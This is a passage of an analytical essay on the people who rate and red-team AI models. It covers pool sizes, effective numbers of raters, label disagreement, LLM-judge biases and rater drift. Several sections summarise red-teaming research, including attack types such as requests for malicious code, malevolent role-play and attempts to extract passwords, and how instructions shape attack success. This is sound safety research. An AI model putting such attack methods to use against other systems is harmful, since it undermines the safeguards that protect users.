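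### Red-teamers and the attacks nobody tried

Anthropic's red-team records are more complete. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that 324 American workers made 38,961 attacks, and that about 50 of them made roughly 80 per cent. Those 50 averaged about 620 attacks each, and the others about 28. The effective number of workers, meaning the number of equally active workers that would give the same concentration, is at most about 77.

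Ganguli and colleagues checked whether the concentration had distorted their comparison of models. They fitted a statistical model with a separate baseline for each worker, and their main results held. This is good evidence that a few busy or talented attackers did not determine which model looked safest, but it can't show whether the attackers as a group missed something.

The red-team workers missed some kinds of attack. The models had learned partly from computer code, yet the researchers found no attack in the workers' dataset that asked for malicious code. The dataset also lacks an attack that Anthropic's own staff discovered, in which asking a model to play a malevolent character could produce harmful replies. Some workers used a template, repeatedly asking for an insult that began with a given letter and targeted a given group. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this to piece rates,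 which reward quantity.

An effective number is therefore a poor guide to the quality of a red team. Averaging over more people makes a preference estimate more reliable, but 77 red-teamers with the same idea will find the same fault. A red team needs people who think of different attacks, and one security engineer may add more new attacks than another hundred general workers.

### Why developers keep pools small

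Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI said they kept the team small, at about 40 people, because this allowed "high-bandwidth communication" with contractors who were doing the job full-time. The researchers rewrote the instructions as they learned what they wanted to measure, and answered questions about borderline cases in a shared chat room.

Anthropic's experience suggests that a small pool also lets researchers get to know each rater's work. Bai and colleagues tried having workers review one another's conversations and found that agreement between a worker and their reviewer was a poor measure of quality. People who raised difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores, because the better reply was harder to identify. An automatic filter for agreement would have penalised some of the most useful workers. Staff could avoid that mistake by reading the conversations themselves, but only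 for a limited number of workers.

Ganguli and colleagues needed people to read and classify 1,000 of the attacks, many of them unpleasant. Professionals who manage such work advised them to build a community in which workers could support one another, so they restricted the task to Upwork freelancers they already had a closer relationship with and set up a Slack channel for daily contact. Fifteen people answered the wellbeing surveys, and most reported little distress.

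These are good reasons for a small pool whose job is to apply the designers' standards to new cases, which is largely what OpenAI's contractors did. The researchers told them to put helpfulness first during training, then truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Forty people changed their priorities because a few researchers told them to, which is desirable in staff but not in a sample of the public.

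The same reasons are much weaker if a developer wants to know what people in general prefer. Close contact spreads the researchers' views among the raters, and Ouyang and colleagues accept that their contractors were "clearly not representative" of the model's users. The welfare argument still applies, but a developer could address it with several small groups that don't talk to one another.

### Larger pools, and the small groups inside them

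*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents Community Alignment, a public dataset built to capture how preferences differ. The team, mostly researchers at Meta, used a data-labelling firm to recruit 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who made 233,319 comparisons. Raters were instructed to rely on their own opinions and not to consider what the company might value.

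The median rater completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249. Each conversation had two to four turns, with one comparison per turn. Even the most unequal split of the work consistent with these figures gives an effective number of raters above 400. The true figure is probably much higher, because raters made a mean of about 65 comparisons and a median of 67, and the mean would normally be well above the median if a few people had done most of the work.

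Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, went further and limited each rater to one set of six items. They recruited 599 raters through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, to judge whether AI agents that send messages for their users disclose too much. After quality control, 3,516 judgments remained, so the effective number of raters is between 586 and 599.

| Source | Raters | Reported division of work | Effective number |
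|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | About 40 | None | At most 40 |
| Bai and colleagues | Total not stated | About 20 people did 80% | At most 31 |
| Ganguli and colleagues (attacks) | 324 | About 50 people did 80% | At most 77 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3,603 | Median 26 conversations, maximum 249 | Over 400, probably far more |
| Tamber and colleagues | 599 | At most six items each | 586 to 599 |

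These numbers describe whole datasets, and far fewer people judged any one answer. In Community Alignment, at least ten raters judged each of 2,582 prompts, but individual raters wrote many of the other prompts for their own conversations. In PrivacyAlign, the median training item has judgments from just two people.

Two raters can have a lot of influence because of how Tamber and colleagues use the judgments. In one of their training methods, an LLM judge scores the agent's new attempts at a task while reading what human raters wrote about earlier attempts at the same task. One scenario involves an email to a school about a child's eyesight, with a draft that mentions the family's financial difficulties. If two raters see nothing wrong with mentioning them, the judge has only their opinions to consider, not those of the other 597. The judge may disregard the raters, and the agent learns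 from many scenarios at once, so a single odd opinion won't necessarily decide how it behaves. But far fewer than 599 people are consulted about any particular disclosure.

Raters in a large pool can also share a bias because they were all selected by the same criteria. The firm that recruited for Community Alignment required some proficiency in English, even from raters who worked in Portuguese, Italian, French or Hindi. Zhang and colleagues warn that the results may not represent places where people don't speak English. Tamber and colleagues required an undergraduate degree, fluent English, 200 earlier submissions on Prolific and an approval rate of at least 99 per cent from previous customers. The approval requirement screens out careless workers, but it may also favour people practised at giving customers what they want. If so, recruiting more people on the same terms would not correct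 the bias.

### Professionals on short projects

Small groups inside large pools are probably a greater problem in professional work. If OpenAI's physicians shared their reviewing equally, each has judged about 2,700 example responses, but only a handful of the physicians may cover a subject such as prostate cancer.

Expert raters also cost more than the crowdworkers of 2022. Ganguli and colleagues paid $20 an hour on Upwork, and enough per task on Mechanical Turk to match California's $15 minimum wage. The firm that supplied Community Alignment's raters paid $28 to $90 an hour, depending on education and country. High rates give developers a financial reason to hire few experts and give each one a lot of work. Developers may not do this, however, and Community Alignment is a counterexample.

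The work also comes in bursts. Community Alignment's raters worked in two periods in 2025, each lasting less than four weeks. The commercial market looks unstable too, given the dismissals from ChatGPT projects and the winding-down of Sama described earlier. This evidence is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI raters are a small, settled group.

But a particular project can keep the same people even when turnover across the industry is high. At Anthropic in 2022, the general workforce changed during the research while the select group stayed on. Similarly, an agency with 10,000 contractors could keep the same fifteen on medical questions for a year or replace all fifteen every month, and the total wouldn't show which it had done.

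Dismissing raters does not necessarily change the standard applied, since their replacements may have to pass the same entry test. Commercial labelling today plausibly relies on a large, insecure workforce divided into small project teams and supervised by a more permanent core of people who write the tests and settle disputes. Reports support the claim of a large, insecure workforce fairly well. The small teams and permanent core are inferred from how labelling projects worked in 2022 and from the economics of hiring experts.

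### Labels that outlast the people who gave them

In the early 2020s, Anthropic's red-teamers picked the more harmful of two replies at each turn of an attack. Anthropic used the choices from attacks on one large model to train a reward model that scored how harmless a reply was. It then used the reward model to help produce two more kinds of chatbot. One generated 16 candidate replies and showed only those with the best scores, and the other learned through RLHF to write high-scoring replies.

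Ganguli and colleagues also used the reward model to measure how well all 38,961 attacks had worked, so the workers' judgments about harm shaped both the training and the test of whether it had succeeded. If most workers had overlooked some kind of harm, the chatbot would not have learned to avoid it, and the harmlessness score might not have reflected it. The researchers partly guarded against this by also asking attackers to rate their own success, and the two measures did not always match.

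Anthropic then published its preference data. In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained new reward models on it for their work on hidden context, described in the previous section. They did not need the original workers, who may have left the job by then. Retraining on old labels reproduces the views those workers held in 2022, including any they have since changed.

Someone who reuses the preference data can't easily correct for the concentration of work, because the public version does not separate the labels by rater. Zhang and colleagues list the number of conversations per rater as unknown. Each attack in the red-team dataset, however, has an anonymous worker identifier, which a researcher could use to give the 50 busiest attackers less weight or to see how the results change without them.

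The published headcounts are also easy to misread. Anthropic's demographic survey was answered by 115 general workers and a separate group of 28 select workers, so at least 143 people worked on its preference data, and Ganguli and colleagues mention 324 red-teamers. Zhang and colleagues instead report 115 annotators, with most of the labels from a subset of 28. Similarly, *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what AI developers disclose, repeats OpenAI's finding that 75 per cent of InstructGPT's raters were under 35. Only 19 of the roughly 40 contractors answered that question, so the figure describes about 14 people.

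### What is missing from the public record

*Decoding Alignment* found no further information about how OpenAI hired, selected and prepared annotators for GPT-4, released in 2023, or for its follow-up work. The survey dates from August 2025, so it doesn't cover what developers have published about the models of 2026. OpenAI's more recent account of its health work gives a headcount and the number of responses reviewed, but these are not enough to calculate an effective number for medicine, let alone for prostate cancer.

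Organisations may withhold some of this information for reasons that have little to do with the raters. Ganguli and colleagues observe that organisations have strong reasons not to share red-team findings, which can be offensive or embarrassing, or can reveal weaknesses that others could exploit. They published their own findings partly to encourage others to do the same, after deciding that the benefit to researchers outweighed the risk that someone would train a harmful model on the data.

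A developer could show how labelling work is divided without publishing any prompts, answers or attacks. It could publish a table with one row for each anonymous rater, listing the subject, the number of labels and the dates of the first and last labels. Outsiders could then calculate the effective number of raters in each subject and see how long the busiest raters had been labelling. They would still need to know who set the entry test, and in a very small specialty the developer might have to merge some rows to protect raters' identities.

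## Studies that compare one group of raters with another

Outsiders can't see most developers' records, but with a dataset that lists who contributed what, they can study what happens when different raters judge the same items. Such a study can show that a model depends on who supplied its data, but it can't show drift or capture.

### Models that learned their contributors' habits

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examined three datasets that test reading and reasoning using text written by crowdworkers. In OpenBookQA, 84 people wrote 5,457 science questions. In CommonsenseQA, 132 people wrote 11,096 questions about everyday knowledge. MNLI was far larger, with 380 contributors and 402,517 pairs of sentences, and a model had to decide whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. In the two smaller datasets, a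 handful of people wrote most of the questions, and one worker wrote 24 per cent of OpenBookQA.

Geva and colleagues trained BERT, then a leading language model, on each dataset with and without a code that identified the writer. The code raised accuracy from 52.2 to 56.4 per cent on OpenBookQA, from 53.6 to 55.3 on CommonsenseQA and from 82.9 to 84.5 on MNLI. The CommonsenseQA gain was small enough to be chance. Knowing who wrote a science question should help answer it only if writers have habits that give the answer away, such as making the correct option the longest.

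BERT could often identify the writer from the text alone, without the code. The researchers tested it on the five most prolific writers in each dataset, using a scale where 1 is perfect. It scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five in CommonsenseQA and 0.8 for the most prolific writer in OpenBookQA, but below 0.5 for the five in MNLI.

The researchers then tested BERT on examples written by people whose work it had never seen. They held back all the OpenBookQA questions by five minor contributors, trained on the rest, and repeated this with four other groups of five. Each time, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size. The largest drop was measured on only about 44 questions, so its exact size is unreliable, but chance is unlikely to explain large drops in all five trials. In the other two datasets, accuracy fell in about half the trials, by up to 10 points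 in CommonsenseQA and 5 in MNLI.

To test whether some of these people simply wrote harder questions, Geva and colleagues moved 10 to 30 per cent of each of the most prolific contributors' questions into the training set. Accuracy on that person's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. If the questions had only been harder, accuracy would have stayed low, so BERT must have been learning the writer's style. Accuracy on MNLI barely changed, which the researchers suggest may be due to the dataset's size and its more even division of work.

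These contributors wrote text, which reveals much more of a person's habits than a choice between two answers, so the result applies most directly to red-teamers, rubric authors and people who write model answers. Geva and colleagues recommend that nobody contribute to both the training set and the test set. A developer who has the same physicians write the rubrics for both would break that rule, and could mistake a model's grasp of those physicians' habits for medical knowledge.

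### Experts and crowdworkers judging the same answers

A more recent study, *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), analysed preference labels, the data used in RLHF. The labels came from MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The dataset's creators had assumed that people within each group would not vary, but the two experts judging a comparison disagreed 50.1 per cent of the time.

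With two people on each side, the analyst needs a tie-breaking rule whenever a pair disagrees. Jha avoided this by concentrating on the 2,885 items where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers. The two pairs gave different labels on 23.6 per cent of these items. They named opposite winners on 9.2 per cent, about 265 items, and in the other disagreements one pair had called a tie. Jha found similar rates in MT-Bench, an older set of chatbot comparisons. Its creators differed from the experts they recruited on 30.5 per cent of 246 comparable items, and the two groups named opposite winners on 8.5 per cent.

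The reversal rate across all of MultiPref depends on how split pairs are counted. If every split counts as a tie, the 265 clear reversals are 2.5 per cent of all items. Jha's rule for the main ranking turns splits into wins wherever it can, and under that rule the rate is 29.8 per cent.

Some of this is ordinary disagreement between individuals and would appear even if experts and crowdworkers had identical tastes. Suppose that on every item each person has a 67 per cent chance of preferring one answer, a 20 per cent chance of preferring the other and a 13 per cent chance of calling a tie. Any two people then disagree about half the time, as the experts did. When both pairs are unanimous, they still name opposite winners 14 per cent of the time and give different labels about 20 per cent of the time. This is only an illustration, because real items vary in how clear-cut they are, but its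 results are close to Jha's. Isolating the effect of expertise would also require comparing one pair of crowdworkers with another, and MultiPref has only one such pair per item. The dataset is therefore good evidence that a label depends on who gave it, but weaker evidence that this is because experts and crowdworkers differ.

Few datasets allow even this limited comparison between groups of raters. Jha tried two others but had to abandon them, because no two people rated the same item in PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots, and HelpSteer2 provided only combined scores. Xu and colleagues note that a later release of HelpSteer2 includes individual ratings, and urge other developers to do the same.

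### Why a longer ranking would probably change

Jha also used each pool's labels to rank the six models by win rate. Experts and crowdworkers often disagreed on single items, but their labels produced the same order, and the same thing happened with MT-Bench. Most of the reversals cancelled out, because a model that lost some comparisons when the crowd replaced the experts also won others.

They didn't cancel out completely. Changing pools moved the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Two neighbours in the ranking swap places if the lower one gains on the higher one by more than the gap between them. The difference between their shifts has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The gaps in MultiPref were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. The two models 0.8 points apart had a 38 per cent chance of swapping, but did not. When Jha repeatedly resampled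 the items, at least one model changed place in 28 per cent of the samples.

Ranking more models within the same 20-point range leaves smaller gaps and more pairs of neighbours that could swap. Ten evenly spaced models form nine such pairs, each with about a 20 per cent chance of swapping, so the chance that all nine keep their order is roughly 0.8 to the ninth power, or 14 per cent. The last column below gives Jha's estimates.

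| Models in the ranking | Gap between neighbours | Chance that a given pair swaps | Chance that at least one model moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 34% | 99.97% |
| 50 | 0.4 points | 44% | Almost 100% |

The extrapolation assumes that the models' shifts are independent and follow a bell curve, and Jha had only six models to check this with. It also counts every swap in rank, however trivial. A customer choosing between two models 0.4 points apart loses nothing if they swap ranks, though a company that advertises first place might care a great deal.

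Chance also explains some of the 1.9-point shift. Each model took part in about 3,500 comparisons. If the raters' choices were independent, a model's win rate would still differ by about 1 point between two pools with identical tastes. The two pools probably favoured somewhat different models, but a developer who replaced one set of crowdworkers with another should also expect some reshuffling of the models.

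Jha argues that anything that uses labels one at a time inherits the full disagreement, and lists reward models as a likely case but doesn't test one. This seems too pessimistic for reward models, which learn general patterns from thousands of labels. Random disagreement should largely average out in training, as label noise did in the earlier sampling formula. A reward model would instead pick up any consistent difference in taste, such as a crowd's liking for longer answers.

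### LLM judges that lean towards the crowd

Developers often justify an LLM judge by reporting how often it agrees with people, and Jha tested whether the choice of people matters. Three judges, two of Alibaba's Qwen models and Google's Gemma 4, each compared 2,500 pairs of answers from MultiPref in both orders. Where a judge gave the same verdict in both orders, it agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts. The gap was 6.9 percentage points for the larger Qwen model, 5.2 for the smaller one and 3.7 for Gemma. When Jha included the pairs where a judge's verdict changed with the order, all three still agreed more often with the crowd, by 2.2 to 4.3 points, but for two of them the gap could be due to chance.

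Nobody yet knows why. Jha first thought that the judges' inconsistency was hiding their true leaning. If so, the most consistent judge should have leaned the most, but it leaned the least, and Jha withdrew the explanation. Another possibility is that the judges had learned paid crowdworkers' preferences from their developers' training data before they saw MultiPref. Jha could not test this because the source of that data was not known to Jha.

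The order of the answers and the reply format affect a judge's verdicts more than its leaning towards the crowd does. Reversing the order of the two answers flipped the larger Qwen model's preference on 44.6 per cent of items and the other two judges' on about 24 per cent. When Jha changed only one judge's reply format, the judge gave the same verdict on just 47.2 per cent of 500 items. A developer who replaces physicians with an LLM judge should worry about these effects first. But the order effect is easy to correct for by asking twice, once in each order, whereas repetition would not remove a leaning that the judges share.

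### How much a rater's background explains

Researchers have mostly compared raters by demographic traits such as age, race and gender. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, recruited 1,484 people, matched to the US population by sex, age and race, for four language tasks. In one, 262 of them rated 1,500 Reddit comments for offensiveness on a scale from 1 to 5. Black raters scored the same comment about 0.29 points higher than White raters on average, and people aged 60 to 64 scored it 0.31 points higher than people aged 18 to 25. Men and women did not differ significantly.

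Pei and Jurgens also compared their raters' scores with the dataset's original labels. The White raters' average scores had a correlation of 0.66 with those labels, against about 0.4 for Black and for Asian raters, and the researchers inferred that White people had probably done the original labeling. The inference is weak because each comment had six or seven ratings from White people and perhaps one from a Black person. An average of several ratings is less noisy than a single rating, so it correlates better with almost anything. At the level of agreement Pei and Jurgens report, averaging six or seven ratings would by itself raise a correlation of 0.4 to about 0.63.

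A researcher needs many ratings of each item to find out how much of the disagreement between raters is due to group membership. Most datasets have three to five ratings per conversation. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 Americans judge the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations and kept the ratings of the 104 who worked carefully. Agreement in that project was low, and *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found that demographic traits predicted its ratings only weakly, but predicted ratings of toxicity and politeness more strongly.

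*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) analysed eight safety datasets. It modelled each rating as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the item, the rater's own stable offset and noise, then measured how much the variance of the offsets shrank when the model also included the raters' age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. On average it shrank by 5.25 per cent. Including the rater's broad cultural zone reduced it by 5.08 per cent. Most of these effects were statistically significant, but roughly 95 per cent of the variance in offsets was between people with the same recorded traits.

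The demographic make-up of a large pool matters even when shared traits account for little of the variance in offsets. If they account for 5 per cent, the offsets of two raters from the same group have a correlation of about 0.05. By the earlier formula, 200 raters from one group then count as about 18 independent ones, and hiring more raters from that group cannot raise the figure above 20.

In a pool of twelve, individual quirks contribute more to the likely error than the group's shared leaning does, so a developer who replaced twelve male urologists with six men and six women would remove only a small part of that error. Hiring more people would help more, and the next most useful step would be to vary where they come from. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that raters without adequate cultural variety would wrongly pass about 10 per cent of the items in the datasets they examined as safe.

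Broad demographic categories may also be too coarse. For *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues asked 630 people, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, how harmful they found about 1,000 AI-generated images. A randomly chosen woman had a 55% chance of giving a higher harm score than a randomly chosen man, where 50% would mean no difference. People agreed with members of their own broad group barely more than with outsiders. Some narrower groups agreed more among themselves. For example, Black Generation Z raters' agreement with one another was 1.38 times their agreement with everyone else.

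Rastogi and colleagues compared these raters with experts trained on a set of safety policies. The experts passed many images that the wider group considered harmful, especially images involving stereotypes. But they were often stricter about violent images, and in the team's earlier work on text conversations they had been stricter overall. So expertise doesn't consistently make raters stricter or more lenient. The study also doesn't show that the experts had a different outlook, because they were applying written policies while the other raters were giving personal reactions.

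### Evidence that a change of raters matters less

OpenAI ran two relevant tests when it built InstructGPT. In the first, contractors who had been hired without an entry test and had supplied none of the training data ranked the models in much the same order as the original contractors. Both groups greatly preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor, GPT-3. This is only partly reassuring, because the difference between the models was large. In 85 per cent of comparisons with GPT-3, OpenAI's contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answer. Like the 11-point gap in Jha's ranking, a difference that large would remain after most changes of rater.

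In a second, more demanding test, OpenAI divided its training contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups' labels and had the models predict the fifth group's choices. They were right 69.6 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for contractors whose labels they had trained on. The contractors agreed with one another only 72.6 per cent of the time, so the reward models did nearly as well on new people as anyone could expect.

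A loss of under 3 points is far smaller than the losses in OpenBookQA, which fits the idea that models pick up less of people's individual habits from their choices between answers than from their writing. The result shows that InstructGPT didn't depend much on any particular eight contractors. But the fifth group had come through the same agencies, passed the same test and followed the same instructions as the other four. If all forty had shared a leaning, the reward models would have learned it from four groups and correctly predicted it in the fifth.

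Other evidence suggests the item matters more than the rater's background. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, had three language models label texts for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness, and compared the labels with those of human raters whose gender, race and education they knew. The best predictor of whether a model agreed with a person was how much the human raters disagreed about that text. The choice of model and the wording of the prompt also mattered more than the person's background. The models agreed slightly more with White raters on the offensiveness and politeness tasks, and slightly more with non-White raters on one of the toxicity tasks.

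Part of this result is true by definition, because a model that gives one label can't agree with most people when they are evenly split. The study also sorted people into two categories for each trait, such as White and non-White, which would hide any differences within each category. Still, no group agreed most with the models in every comparison, which is a good reason to doubt that language models have learned one demographic group's view of offensive speech.

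The two sets of results are compatible. Nearly any pool would reach the same verdict on most items, so the choice of raters makes no difference there. It matters on items where informed people disagree, and it matters more if the pool leans the same way on thousands of them. The reassuring averages are therefore little reason for confidence on the PSA question.

### Traces of raters in finished models

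If a pool of raters influences the models trained on its ratings, that influence should be detectable in the models. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, looked for it in seven publicly available reward models. Elle gave each model questions from American opinion surveys, along with every possible answer, and converted its scores into percentages as if it were a population taking the survey. Elle then measured how close those percentages came to the real answers of 60 demographic groups.

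How closely a reward model matched people in general depended mainly on the model. On a second dataset, the seven models' scores for matching the overall population ranged from 0.732 to 0.930, where 1 is a perfect match. But the models matched broadly the same groups best, with an average correlation of 0.67 between their rankings of the groups. People from the American South and people with less formal education were near the top of these rankings.

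This consistency could have causes other than the raters. Elle did not vary the labelling pool, and reward models can share training data or be built on similar language models. The explanation may also be simpler, since groups whose members are more evenly divided will look closer to any reward model that lacks strong opinions, whoever trained it.

Chatbots use some words, especially "delve", far more than people do. The most popular claim about the traces raters leave in models is that chatbots picked up this habit from raters in African countries, where such words might be more common in formal English. Juzek and Ward (2025) tested part of this claim in two stages in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*.

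Juzek and Ward compared two versions of Meta's Llama model, one trained only to predict text and the other trained further, partly on human preferences. Both versions continued the same 9,853 medical abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared about once in 2.3 million words from the first version and more than a hundred times in 2.2 million words from the second. "Underscore" became 29 times as frequent. Of 814 words that the second version used significantly more than the first, 813 were also more common in its text than in the real abstracts. The later training clearly changed the model's vocabulary, but it also included other steps, such as practice in following instructions. Juzek and Ward consider human feedback the most plausible cause because nobody has linked the other steps to overused words.

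The second stage tested whether people like such words. Juzek and Ward recruited 400 participants from countries in the global South where English is widely used, 90 per cent of them in Africa, because technology companies often hire raters there. Participants chose between two abstracts with the same content and length, one with more of the words that training had boosted. The researchers excluded 187 people, mostly for failing attention checks. In the remaining 4,039 choices, people picked the version with more of these words 52.4 per cent of the time.

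The statistical support for this small preference is weaker than Juzek and Ward report. Their main test gave a highly significant result, but it treats the 4,039 choices as independent, although each participant made up to 20 of them. They also fitted a model that allows for repeated choices by the same person. Its result was highly significant too, but the reported test compares the 52.4 per cent with zero, when it should compare it with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Given the model's own margin of error, a gap of 2.4 points would arise by chance about one time in eight.

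The experiment also did not directly test "delve". The researchers removed every abstract that contained it or any of 20 other notorious words, because readers had already begun to react against them. A similar reaction may explain why participants chose the wordier version only 46.6 per cent of the time when it contained "nuanced".

Even a slight preference could have a large effect, because RLHF magnifies narrow leads, as described earlier. But the experiment did not compare African raters with raters from elsewhere, so it did not test the claim about African raters. Juzek and Ward list other possible explanations. Raters tend to be young, and most of the overused words were already spreading before chatbots arrived. Raters may also skim unfamiliar text and take certain words as a sign of quality. If haste is the cause, moving the work from Nairobi to New York with the same deadlines would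 produce the same vocabulary. There is good evidence that later training causes the overuse and suggestive evidence that raters' preferences are responsible, but no real evidence yet that it matters where the raters live.

### Red-teamers' backgrounds and the faults they find

Different red-team campaigns find different things. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) took almost 4,000 conversations from each of three campaigns and grouped them by theme. The campaigns were their own at Google, Anthropic's from 2022, and a public event at the hacker convention DEF CON. The largest group in Google's data concerned gender and race bias, and the largest in Anthropic's was requests for help with malicious acts. At DEF CON, many people asked the models about their own training or tried to extract passwords and personal data.

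The researchers added about 3,200 conversations in which real users had flagged a chatbot's behaviour. The most common theme in these was ordinary advice and recommendations, with 954 conversations, compared with fewer than 100 in the three campaigns combined. A group about software and image analysis contained 426 flagged conversations but only 12 from the red-teamers. That gap exists partly because the red-teamers couldn't upload files, but it still suggests that very different kinds of red-teamers can overlook the same everyday failures.

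The campaigns differed in their instructions as well as their people. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) rewrote the instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions and gave each version to the same AI attacker, producing 22,500 attacks. Attacks succeeded more often when the description of the risk was very general or very specific than when it was in between. They also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they defined harm. Human testers may react differently, but because instructions alone can change the results, different findings can't simply be attributed to testers' different backgrounds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists both a red team's composition and its instructions as influences on what it finds.

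Weidinger and colleagues ran a fairer test of background by comparing red-teamers within a single campaign. All 225 received instructions that software had assembled from the same template. Many of the instructions told them to make a model produce hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group. The researchers assigned half of these attacks to members of the targeted group and half to outsiders. They expected members to know the relevant stereotypes better, but found no significant difference in how often the attacks succeeded.

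Background did affect how people judged the results. Members of the targeted group said the model had broken the rule on hate speech in 50 per cent of the relevant conversations, while outsiders said so in 41 per cent. For stereotypes the figures were 44 and 41 per cent, a gap that could be chance. Members objected more often to indirect references and supposedly flattering stereotypes, and outsiders objected more often when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive remark. A red team with the right attackers can therefore still miss a fault if the people reviewing the conversations don't recognise it.

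Members and outsiders could also have equal success rates but find different faults. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, studied 20 South Koreans who had attended universities outside Seoul. Many employers and acquaintances in South Korea look down on people who attended these universities. The participants used their experiences of discrimination to devise attacks. The work caused them stress and led some to think worse of their own group, although participants also felt that they were protecting others.

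Kim and colleagues had no comparison group, so their study can't show that graduates of Seoul's universities would have missed these faults. They cite earlier work in which medical professionals who joined a red team found serious clinical risks that technical staff had overlooked. That makes sense, because someone who doesn't know that blood in the urine is a warning sign won't think to hide it in a chatty message. The case for recruiting red-teamers with relevant knowledge is therefore fairly strong. So far, the one direct test described here hasn't supported the idea that a different demographic mix would break models more often.

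## Experiments on how judgments shift and persist in stable groups

A urologist who rejects an answer about PSA tests in March and accepts the same answer in June may have changed their standard, or may have been undecided both times. Telling these apart requires showing the same person the same answers again, which researchers have done with raters and examiners. Psychologists have also replaced the members of small groups one at a time to see whether the group's habits survive.

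### The same rater, asked again

In *Consistency is Key* (2023), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues asked crowdworkers to label 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart. The sixteen people who finished both rounds of all four tasks repeated their earlier answer 74.2 per cent of the time.

| Task | Same rater, two weeks apart | Two different raters |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 74.4% | 68.3% |
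| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Does a phrase refer to something? | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| All four | 74.2% | 66.7% |

Raters contradicted themselves almost as often as they contradicted each other, with a difference of 7.5 points. The researchers had chosen texts on which earlier raters disagreed, so raters are probably more consistent on ordinary texts.

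A quarter of the answers could differ without any rater's opinion having changed. On a two-way choice, someone who has an 85% chance of picking one answer each time, regardless of what they picked before, will match their earlier answer about three times in four. In the earlier sampling formula, this variation is label noise, which averages out over many labels. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two studies in which consistency fell as the interval between answers grew, one covering minutes to days and the other a week to a month. That could be drift, but people also find it harder to repeat an answer they have forgotten.

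Few researchers check whether raters give the same answer when they judge the same item again. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how often raters did so.

Unlike noise, drift changes judgments mostly in one direction. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes among 25 people who labelled dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. They could choose from 20 influence techniques, such as flattery. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, then the first 30 again.

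On average, a technique kept 65 per cent of its original labels. The total number of labels barely changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, but use of "liking" fell by 25 per cent and use of "labeling" rose by 46 per cent. The most common single substitution was from "liking" to "labeling". This looks like a change in standard, and it happened within about a month, with no new instructions about how to judge particular texts.

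Markiewicz and colleagues suggest that the raters were becoming more competent, but the experiment had no correct answers to compare their labels with. A language model given 30 examples matched the raters' labels on the main set of dialogues slightly better when the examples came from the last round (0.536, where 1 is a perfect match) than when they came from the first (0.521). The same raters had labelled the main set, so if they settled into new habits early on, their final labels would match it better than their first ones did, even if the new habits were no more accurate. The raters also became more confident, while their agreement with one another rose only from 0.319 to 0.327, which could be chance. They may well have improved, particularly the psychologists and communication experts among them.

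Some parts of a judgment may be steadier than others. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled the function of each, then repeated the task months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but labeled the segments differently. This is little more than an anecdote because it involves only one reader, but it suggests that a rater could keep noticing the same features of an answer and still change the verdict.

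### When faults become rare

A rater's standard can also shift with what the rater has recently seen. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue end throughout. For the other, that share fell from 50 to 6 per cent between the 200th dot and the 350th. By the end, the second group was calling dots blue that it had earlier called not blue, while the first group's judgments stayed the same.

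The researchers then tried to prevent the effect. They told students that blue dots would become rarer, made the change abrupt, and asked students to judge identical dots identically. The effect appeared every time. In one version they also offered $10 to each of the five most consistent students. By the paper's estimates, the shift was then about 30 per cent smaller than among students given no special instructions. Oddly, it was larger among those who were asked to be consistent but offered no money. When blue dots became more common, students narrowed their idea of blue.

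The same shift also occurred in judgments closer to those of an AI rater. In one study, 48 students looked at 800 computer-generated faces and decided whether each person was a threat. As threatening faces became rare, students began to see a threat in milder ones. In another, 84 students acted as an ethics committee and judged 240 proposals for experiments. As the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4 per cent, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give participants a plant described as a remedy for itching that would actually make them itch.

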